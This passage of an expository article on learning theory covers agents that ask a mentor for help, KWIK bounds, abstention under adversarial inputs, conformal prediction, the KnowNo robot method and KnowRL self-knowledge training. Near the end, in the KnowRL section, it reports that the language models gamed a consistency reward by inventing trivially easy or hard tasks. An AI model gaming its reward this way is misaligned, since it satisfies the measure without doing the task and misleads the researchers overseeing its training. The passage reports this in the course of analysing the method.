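The other is a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In that case, the inputs must come from distributions that are not too concentrated, so that an adversary can't keep choosing exactly the input where the agent is ignorant.

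The algorithm combines an ordinary online learner with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. The learner proposes an action for the current input. It gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent looks for an earlier input, within a distance r, for which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none, it asks.
3. Otherwise it follows the proposal, except that it also asks at random on a small share of steps to keep correcting the learner.

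If the agent acts on a wrong proposal, the mentor must have taken the same action for an input at most r away, so by local generalization the mistake adds at most Lr to the risk. Ordinary learning theory limits the number of mistakes to some M, so the total extra risk is at most LrM.

For a million steps and n = 1, the theorem uses a radius of r = 0.0001. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class, the agent asks 100,000 questions at random and up to 10,000 about unfamiliar inputs. It makes about 100 mistakes, each with an extra risk of at most 0.0001, so the total extra risk is about 0.01.

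In n dimensions, over T steps, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten dimensions instead of one, the agent would ask roughly 720,000 questions in a million steps and still face an extra risk of about 0.5. The number of small regions it has to ask about grows exponentially with n.

### Earning reward in an irreversible world

An agent can survive and still do its task badly. At the end of their paper, Plaut and colleagues asked whether an agent could earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no restarts while asking for help on a vanishing share of time steps. A year later, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it could in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

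Regret here is the difference in total reward between the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same start. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, it keeps losing reward for the rest of the run. There may be infinitely many states, and local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution over next states.

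The agent uses almost the same algorithm as before, and the proof divides its loss into two parts:

- **Worse actions.** The agent may earn less than the mentor would have earned in the same state.
- **Worse states.** The agent's earlier actions may have led it to states where even the mentor would earn less.

Irreversibility matters in the second part because one bad transition can lower the reward on up to T later steps. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so the total loss is at most T + 1 times the bound on extra risk from the catastrophe problem. Since that bound approaches zero as T grows, the average loss per step does too.

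The proof makes this connection by replacing the chance of avoiding catastrophe with the chance of reaching certain sets of states. The agent never observes these chances, so it acts the same way whichever sets the proof considers, and a single run satisfies the bound for all of them.

Both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithms and other factors. For a million steps, this gives:

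| Dimensions | Questions | Average loss per step, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that recordings collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

Kosoy's agent can end up better than its advisor, while theirs is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. But Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses and a finite number of states, and an agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice.

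A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. This suits a machine that can safely do nothing, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to.

### How these agents escape the KWIK lower bounds

A KWIK learner can keep asking forever when it has to learn a threshold on a continuous scale. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that handles thresholds with a limited number of questions for a given T, even if an adversary picks the inputs.

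Suppose a mentor opens a safety valve whenever the pressure, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold unknown to the agent. The agent divides the scale into 10,000 intervals. The first time the pressure falls in an interval, the agent asks the mentor whether to open the valve, and it reuses the answer throughout that interval. After it has used an interval 100 times, it splits the interval in half and makes sure it has an answer for each half.

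The agent can be wrong only in an interval that contains the threshold. If the adversary keeps choosing pressures in that interval, the interval keeps shrinking, and so does the extra risk from each mistake. Over a million steps with L = 1, the agent asks at most 50,000 questions and its total extra risk is at most 0.04.

This agent would fail as a KWIK learner because it sometimes gets the mentor's action wrong. These mistakes are tolerable because leaving the valve shut just above the threshold is only slightly dangerous. The agent's limit on questions also grows with the length of the run, which KWIK learning does not allow.

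Plaut and his co-authors show what happens without local generalization. Suppose the inputs are divided into 10,000 sections, the mentor takes one action in a single hidden section and another action everywhere else, and any mistake is fatal. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has at most a 10 percent chance of finding the hidden section. Over a million random inputs, about 100 will fall there. If the agent hasn't found the section, it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake, either by missing the section or by guessing the wrong one. This class of mentor policies has a VC dimension of only 2, so ordinary online learning would be easy.

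Local generalization doesn't help with every class, either. Two different strings of ten bits are at least a distance of 1 apart, so once r is less than 1, every new string is unfamiliar, and the agent has to ask about all 1,024 of them if they come up. A mistake-bound learner would make at most ten errors on conjunctions of ten variables, but that limit doesn't help if each error could be fatal.

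Kosoy, and Cohen and colleagues, instead assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses and accept a small chance of a harmful error. For Kosoy's finite list, the KWIK bound was already finite, since enumeration without noise needs at most N − 1 questions for N hypotheses. Her method also handles chance events and an advisor who doesn't always do the same thing.

Plaut and his co-authors require the distance between inputs to reflect which differences matter. In their example, two X-rays show spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two X-rays as similar.

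The tank classifier has the same problem. If distance depends mostly on brightness, a picture of an American tank in sunshine will be close to the pictures of Soviet tanks, and the agent may act without asking. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full representation of its inputs, but it must correctly measure the distance to the nearest relevant example. Plaut and his colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody yet knows how to build.

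## What becomes of the guarantee when the learner's assumptions are wrong?

The agents that Plaut and his colleagues designed can act unsafely if they measure the distance between situations wrongly. A KWIK learner has a similar weakness, because its guarantee assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true function. If it doesn't, all the surviving hypotheses may agree on a false answer.

### A refrigerator alarm

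Suppose a hospital refrigerator has an alarm that sounds below 2 degrees and above 8 degrees. A learner has to predict whether the alarm will sound at each whole temperature from 0 to 10. Its designer thought only of overheating, so the hypothesis class contains the 12 rules of the form "the alarm sounds at t degrees or above", with t from 0 to 11. The learner uses enumeration:

1. The first input is 5. The rules disagree, so the learner outputs ⊥ and sees the label "silent". This leaves the rules with t from 6 to 11.
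2. The next input is 8. The rules disagree again, and the label is "silent", which leaves t = 9, 10 and 11.
3. The next input is 9. The label is "sounds", which leaves only t = 9.

The learner now answers every question. Its answers are right from 2 to 10 degrees and wrong at 0 and 1, where it predicts silence.

The order of the inputs can make this much worse. If the first input is 1, the label "sounds" leaves only the rules t = 0 and t = 1. Both predict that the alarm sounds at every temperature from 1 upwards, so after one question the learner is wrong about all seven temperatures from 2 to 8.

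The learner doesn't find out in either case, because it sees no label after a prediction. The labels it does see can't reveal the problem either. It asks for a label only when the surviving rules disagree, and with yes-or-no labels, each possible answer then agrees with at least one of those rules. So the learner always has a rule left that fits everything it has seen.

Random checks, like those in Gangrade and colleagues' method, would eventually expose the error. But the number of checks grows with the length of the run, so a learner that makes them has no KWIK bound.

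### Allowing for an imperfect class

Balsubramani notes that KWIK's accuracy requirement makes no sense when the true function lies outside the class, and that a more general definition has to relax it. Szita and Szepesvári did this in their agnostic KWIK model, which allows the class to have a nonzero *approximation error*. Call this error D, so that some hypothesis in the class is always within D of the truth. A relaxed accuracy requirement can then take the form

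|ŷ − y| ≤ rD + ε,

where r is a fixed number that says how much worse than the best hypothesis the learner may be. When D = 0, this is the ordinary KWIK requirement.

The change doesn't help with the refrigerator, because yes-or-no answers are either right or completely wrong, so a single exception makes D equal to 1. Zhang and Chaudhuri's method of counting exceptions suits that case better, but it has to allow some mistakes. The agnostic requirement is useful for numerical predictions, which can be slightly wrong.

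For a finite class without noise, a small change to enumeration is enough. Suppose a learner has to predict the temperature of a room and has N candidate formulas, one of which is always within 1 degree of the truth. It discards a formula only if a label shows that the formula was wrong by more than 1 degree. For each new input, it looks at the range of the remaining predictions:

- **The range is at most 2 degrees.** The learner answers with the midpoint. This is at most 1 degree from the good formula's prediction, which is at most 1 degree from the truth, so the answer is wrong by at most 2 degrees.
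- **The range is more than 2 degrees.** The learner outputs ⊥. No temperature is within 1 degree of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so the label removes at least one formula.

The learner therefore asks at most N − 1 questions, as in ordinary enumeration, but its answers may be wrong by 2D.

No learner can guarantee a smaller error in general, even with only two formulas. Suppose one always predicts 19 degrees and the other always predicts 21. The adversary keeps choosing new inputs and labels each of them 20, so neither formula is ever ruled out. The true value at the next input could be anywhere from 18 to 22, so any prediction could be wrong by 2 degrees. A learner that must do better has to keep asking about every new input.

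### Nearly linear functions

If the target is exactly linear in 1,000 dimensions and there is no noise, a learner asks at most 1,000 questions. It can need many more if the target is only within 0.2 of some linear function, even when the learner's answers may be wrong by 0.45 (r = 2 and ε = 0.05).

In 1,000 dimensions, one can find about 22,000 unit vectors that are almost perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of any two lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality shows that vectors with entries of equal size and random signs can form such a set. The adversary uses these vectors as inputs and labels each one 0.

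The learner can't predict the next label, because two targets still fit the labels seen so far. One is 0 everywhere, which is a linear function. The other is 1 at the new input and 0 at all the rest. The second is not linear, but the linear function whose weight vector equals the new input stays within 0.2 of it, giving exactly 1 at that input and between −0.2 and 0.2 at the others. Since no number is within 0.45 of both 0 and 1, the learner has to ask, and the same argument applies to all 22,000 inputs. With 2,000 dimensions, the construction gives more than 480 million inputs.

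The same obstacle appears in bandit problems. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) cites two results from 2020 on payoffs that are linear up to an error ε. In this setting, finding an action whose payoff is within a constant multiple of ε of the best may take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the dimension.

Szita and Szepesvári likewise found that agnostic KWIK learning can be much slower than ordinary KWIK learning, even for simple problems. But they also found that an efficient agnostic learner for the model of the world still produces an efficient reinforcement learning agent, as an ordinary KWIK learner does in KWIK-Rmax.

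But such an agent can only do as well as its model allows. Suppose the best model in the class has transition probabilities that are wrong by 0.01, and the learner's are wrong by twice that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the simulation lemma bounds the agent's error in estimating a policy's value at 1.8, when the highest possible value is 10. More experience doesn't reduce this error. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 198, which is more than the highest possible value of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

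### Random inputs with an adversary's additions

Another way to weaken the KWIK requirements is to keep the assumption about the class and change the one about the inputs. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a stream of inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, into which an adversary may insert any number of its own. The learner isn't told which ones the adversary inserted. A doctor, for example, sees mostly ordinary patients but occasionally one whose illness lies outside her experience.

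For each input, the learner predicts yes or no, or abstains, and either way it then sees the correct label. Its score is the number of wrong predictions on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on random inputs. Abstentions on inserted inputs don't count.

Thresholds show why this helps. An adversary can force a KWIK learner to ask forever about a threshold on a continuous scale, and can force a mistake-bound learner to be wrong forever. Suppose instead that random inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the learner knows this. It keeps track of the interval in which the threshold may lie:

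1. When an input falls inside the interval, it divides the interval into two parts, one for each label. The learner predicts the label that goes with the longer part.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the threshold must be in the shorter part, so each mistake cuts the interval at least in half.
3. Once the interval is shorter than one millionth, the learner abstains on every input inside it.

The learner makes at most 20 mistakes, because 20 halvings bring the interval below one millionth. Over a million steps, it abstains on fewer than one random input on average. The adversary can keep inserting inputs in the interval that remains, but abstentions on those inputs don't count.

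For more complicated classes, Goel and colleagues replace the length of the interval with a *shattering probability*, the chance that the surviving hypotheses can label k random inputs in every possible way. The learner predicts when a mistake would greatly reduce this probability and abstains when neither label would reduce it much. If the learner knows the distribution of the random inputs, its expected score over T steps is of order d² log T for a class of VC dimension d.

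Blanchard and colleagues have since improved this to d log T. Goel's learner works through the values of k one at a time and can make a new batch of mistakes at each. The newer learner adds up the probabilities for all values of k, with larger weights for larger k, and uses that one total to limit its mistakes. For d = 10 and a million steps, it makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two random inputs.

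Learning is much harder when the learner doesn't know the distribution, because it has to judge what is normal from a history that the adversary may have filled with strange examples. Goel and colleagues handled only a few classes in this setting, including thresholds and rectangles. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) covered every class of finite VC dimension, with order T^(3/4) mistakes in T steps, or about 32,000 in a million. If the adversary chooses its inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues' method reduces both the mistakes and the abstentions on random inputs to order √(dT), or about 3,200 in a million steps for d = 10, and they prove that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case.

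If the adversary reacts to the learner, the known limits are much weaker. For linear classifiers with p weights, the limit on abstentions includes a factor of p⁵. With ten weights and a million steps, this limit is more than a million abstentions.

Abstaining without penalty is realistic in some applications. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next and starts work on it early. On an unusual input it can wait for the answer, as a processor that never guesses would. It is less realistic when each abstention calls a doctor or a driver, since an adversary could take up any amount of that person's time. The guarantee also still requires the true function to belong to the class. If it doesn't, the refrigerator learner would at least discover its error here, because it would see the label after its first wrong prediction, but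 the theorem doesn't cover what it should do next.

### Neural networks

Neither change makes a useful KWIK bound for neural networks achievable. Learning even a single rectified linear unit, one of their basic components, requires exponentially many questions, and any class of networks that can represent such a unit is at least as hard to learn. Abernethy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that noisy linear regression was the richest problem with a known KWIK algorithm, and researchers have since found one for Gaussian processes.

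A trained network does produce a probability for each possible answer, so it might seem enough to let it answer whenever the highest probability is above 90 percent. But nothing guarantees that the network is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90 percent. *Conformal prediction* uses a separate set of labelled examples to turn such numbers into a guarantee:

1. The designer sets aside n labelled examples that the network didn't see in training.
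2. For each one, the designer computes a score that is high if the network did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
3. The designer chooses an error rate α and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, the method outputs the set of all answers whose score is at most q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every answer the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. The set then has one answer for an input with probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, and two for an input with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

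The set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. To see why, suppose the 99 old examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. When all 100 scores are sorted, the score of the new example's correct answer is then equally likely to be in any position. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts it no higher than the cutoff.

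This argument assumes nothing about the network or the true function. A bad network produces larger sets, but it doesn't make them wrong more often. Conformal prediction therefore avoids the assumption that ruined the refrigerator learner, at the price of a strong assumption about the inputs:

| | True function | Inputs | Wrong answers | Don't-know replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK | In the class | Chosen by an adversary | None, except in a failed run | A fixed total |
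| Agnostic KWIK | Within D of the class | Chosen by an adversary | Errors up to a multiple of D | A fixed total, which may be exponential |
| Goel and colleagues | In the class | Random, plus an adversary's additions | A limited number | Few on random inputs, no limit on the rest |
| Conformal prediction | Anything | Exchangeable | At most a share α on average | No limit |

### What 90 percent means

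The guarantee is an average over all inputs and may not hold for a particular kind of input. If 80 percent of cases are easy and their sets contain the right answer 99 percent of the time, the overall rate is still 90 percent even if the sets for hard cases contain it only 54 percent of the time.

The guaranteed 90% rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent examples, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

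A machine that acts when the set has one answer and asks a person otherwise will take a wrong action in at most a tenth of all cases, but its error rate when it acts alone can be much higher. If it asks for help in 80 percent of cases, all the errors could fall in the other 20 percent, and half of the actions it takes alone would be wrong. KWIK's δ is a stronger guarantee because it limits the chance of any wrong answer in the whole run.

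Exchangeability fails whenever new inputs differ systematically from the old ones. In the tank parable, the designer would probably calibrate the network on photographs from the same collection, with Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. The network does very well on these, so the cutoff is low and most sets contain one answer. An American tank in sunshine would then get a set containing only "Soviet", so the system would not ask anyone for the answer.

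An agent that learns from the people it asks can itself break the assumption that its calibration data represent the cases it meets. It asks only about cases it finds difficult, so if it adds the answers to its calibration data, difficult cases become overrepresented.

### Robots that ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo (for "Know When You Don't Know"), a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A large language model proposes several possible next steps, and conformal prediction selects a subset of them. If the subset contains one step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person for help.

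Suppose someone tells a robot to bring the cup, and a red cup and a blue cup are on the table. The language model gives a probability of 0.5 to fetching the red cup, 0.4 to the blue cup and 0.1 to a sponge. With a cutoff probability of 0.2, both cups remain, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the person had said "the red cup", the model would probably have put nearly all its probability on one option, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

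The method is designed to ask for as little help as possible, and smaller prediction sets mean fewer questions, but it has no KWIK bound. A KWIK learner eventually stops asking because it learns from each label. A robot with a fixed model and cutoff does not learn from the answers, so it will ask about two cups as often in its second year as in its first.

If each step of a five-step task has an independent 90 percent chance of a correct set, all five sets are correct only 59 percent of the time. A designer can avoid this by calibrating on complete tasks, so that each task counts as one example and the 90 percent applies to all its steps together. The tasks must then be exchangeable, which is doubtful if the designer collected them in one kitchen and the robot works in another.

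### Training a language model to judge its own abilities

KnowNo adds a test to a language model without changing the model itself. Another approach is to train the model to judge its own abilities better. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, cite earlier research in which even leading language models misjudged their competence in more than one case in five. They tested a remedy on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

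The method uses no human labels during training. Starting from a few examples, the model generates tasks that it classifies as feasible or infeasible for itself. It then classifies each task eight separate times, and the reward is the share of those classifications that match the majority. If six of the eight are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn higher rewards, and the cycle repeats up to 30 times.

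Kale and Dhami measured the results with two tests. In the first, the model generated feasible and infeasible tasks and then had to classify them consistently, 250 times for each kind. The second used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, a public dataset. They scored it by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after | F1 before | F1 after |
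|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.0% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

The abstract reports accuracy gains "as high as 28%", which is the relative gain for Llama, whose score rose by 9.4 percentage points. Even after training, both models failed the consistency test more often than they passed it, and progress had nearly stopped by the last few cycles.

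The F1 scores are modest too. On the usual definition, a program that called all 1,000 questions unanswerable would score 66.7 percent, which is higher than Llama's final score and slightly below Qwen's. The experiment compares each model only with its own untrained version, so it doesn't show whether another method would have done better. Both models date from 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading systems, whose self-knowledge may be quite different.

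A deeper problem is that the reward measures agreement, not accuracy. A model that called every task feasible all eight times would earn the full reward. Kale and Dhami saw their models exploit the reward by inventing tasks too simple or too complicated to cause disagreement. They added filters to remove these tasks, repetitive tasks, and tasks with telltale keywords.

KnowRL also doesn't test whether a model asks for help at the right time, since the model has no one to ask in either test. KnowRL's training lacks the outside labels that correct a KWIK learner, so nothing corrects a model that is consistently wrong about its own abilities.
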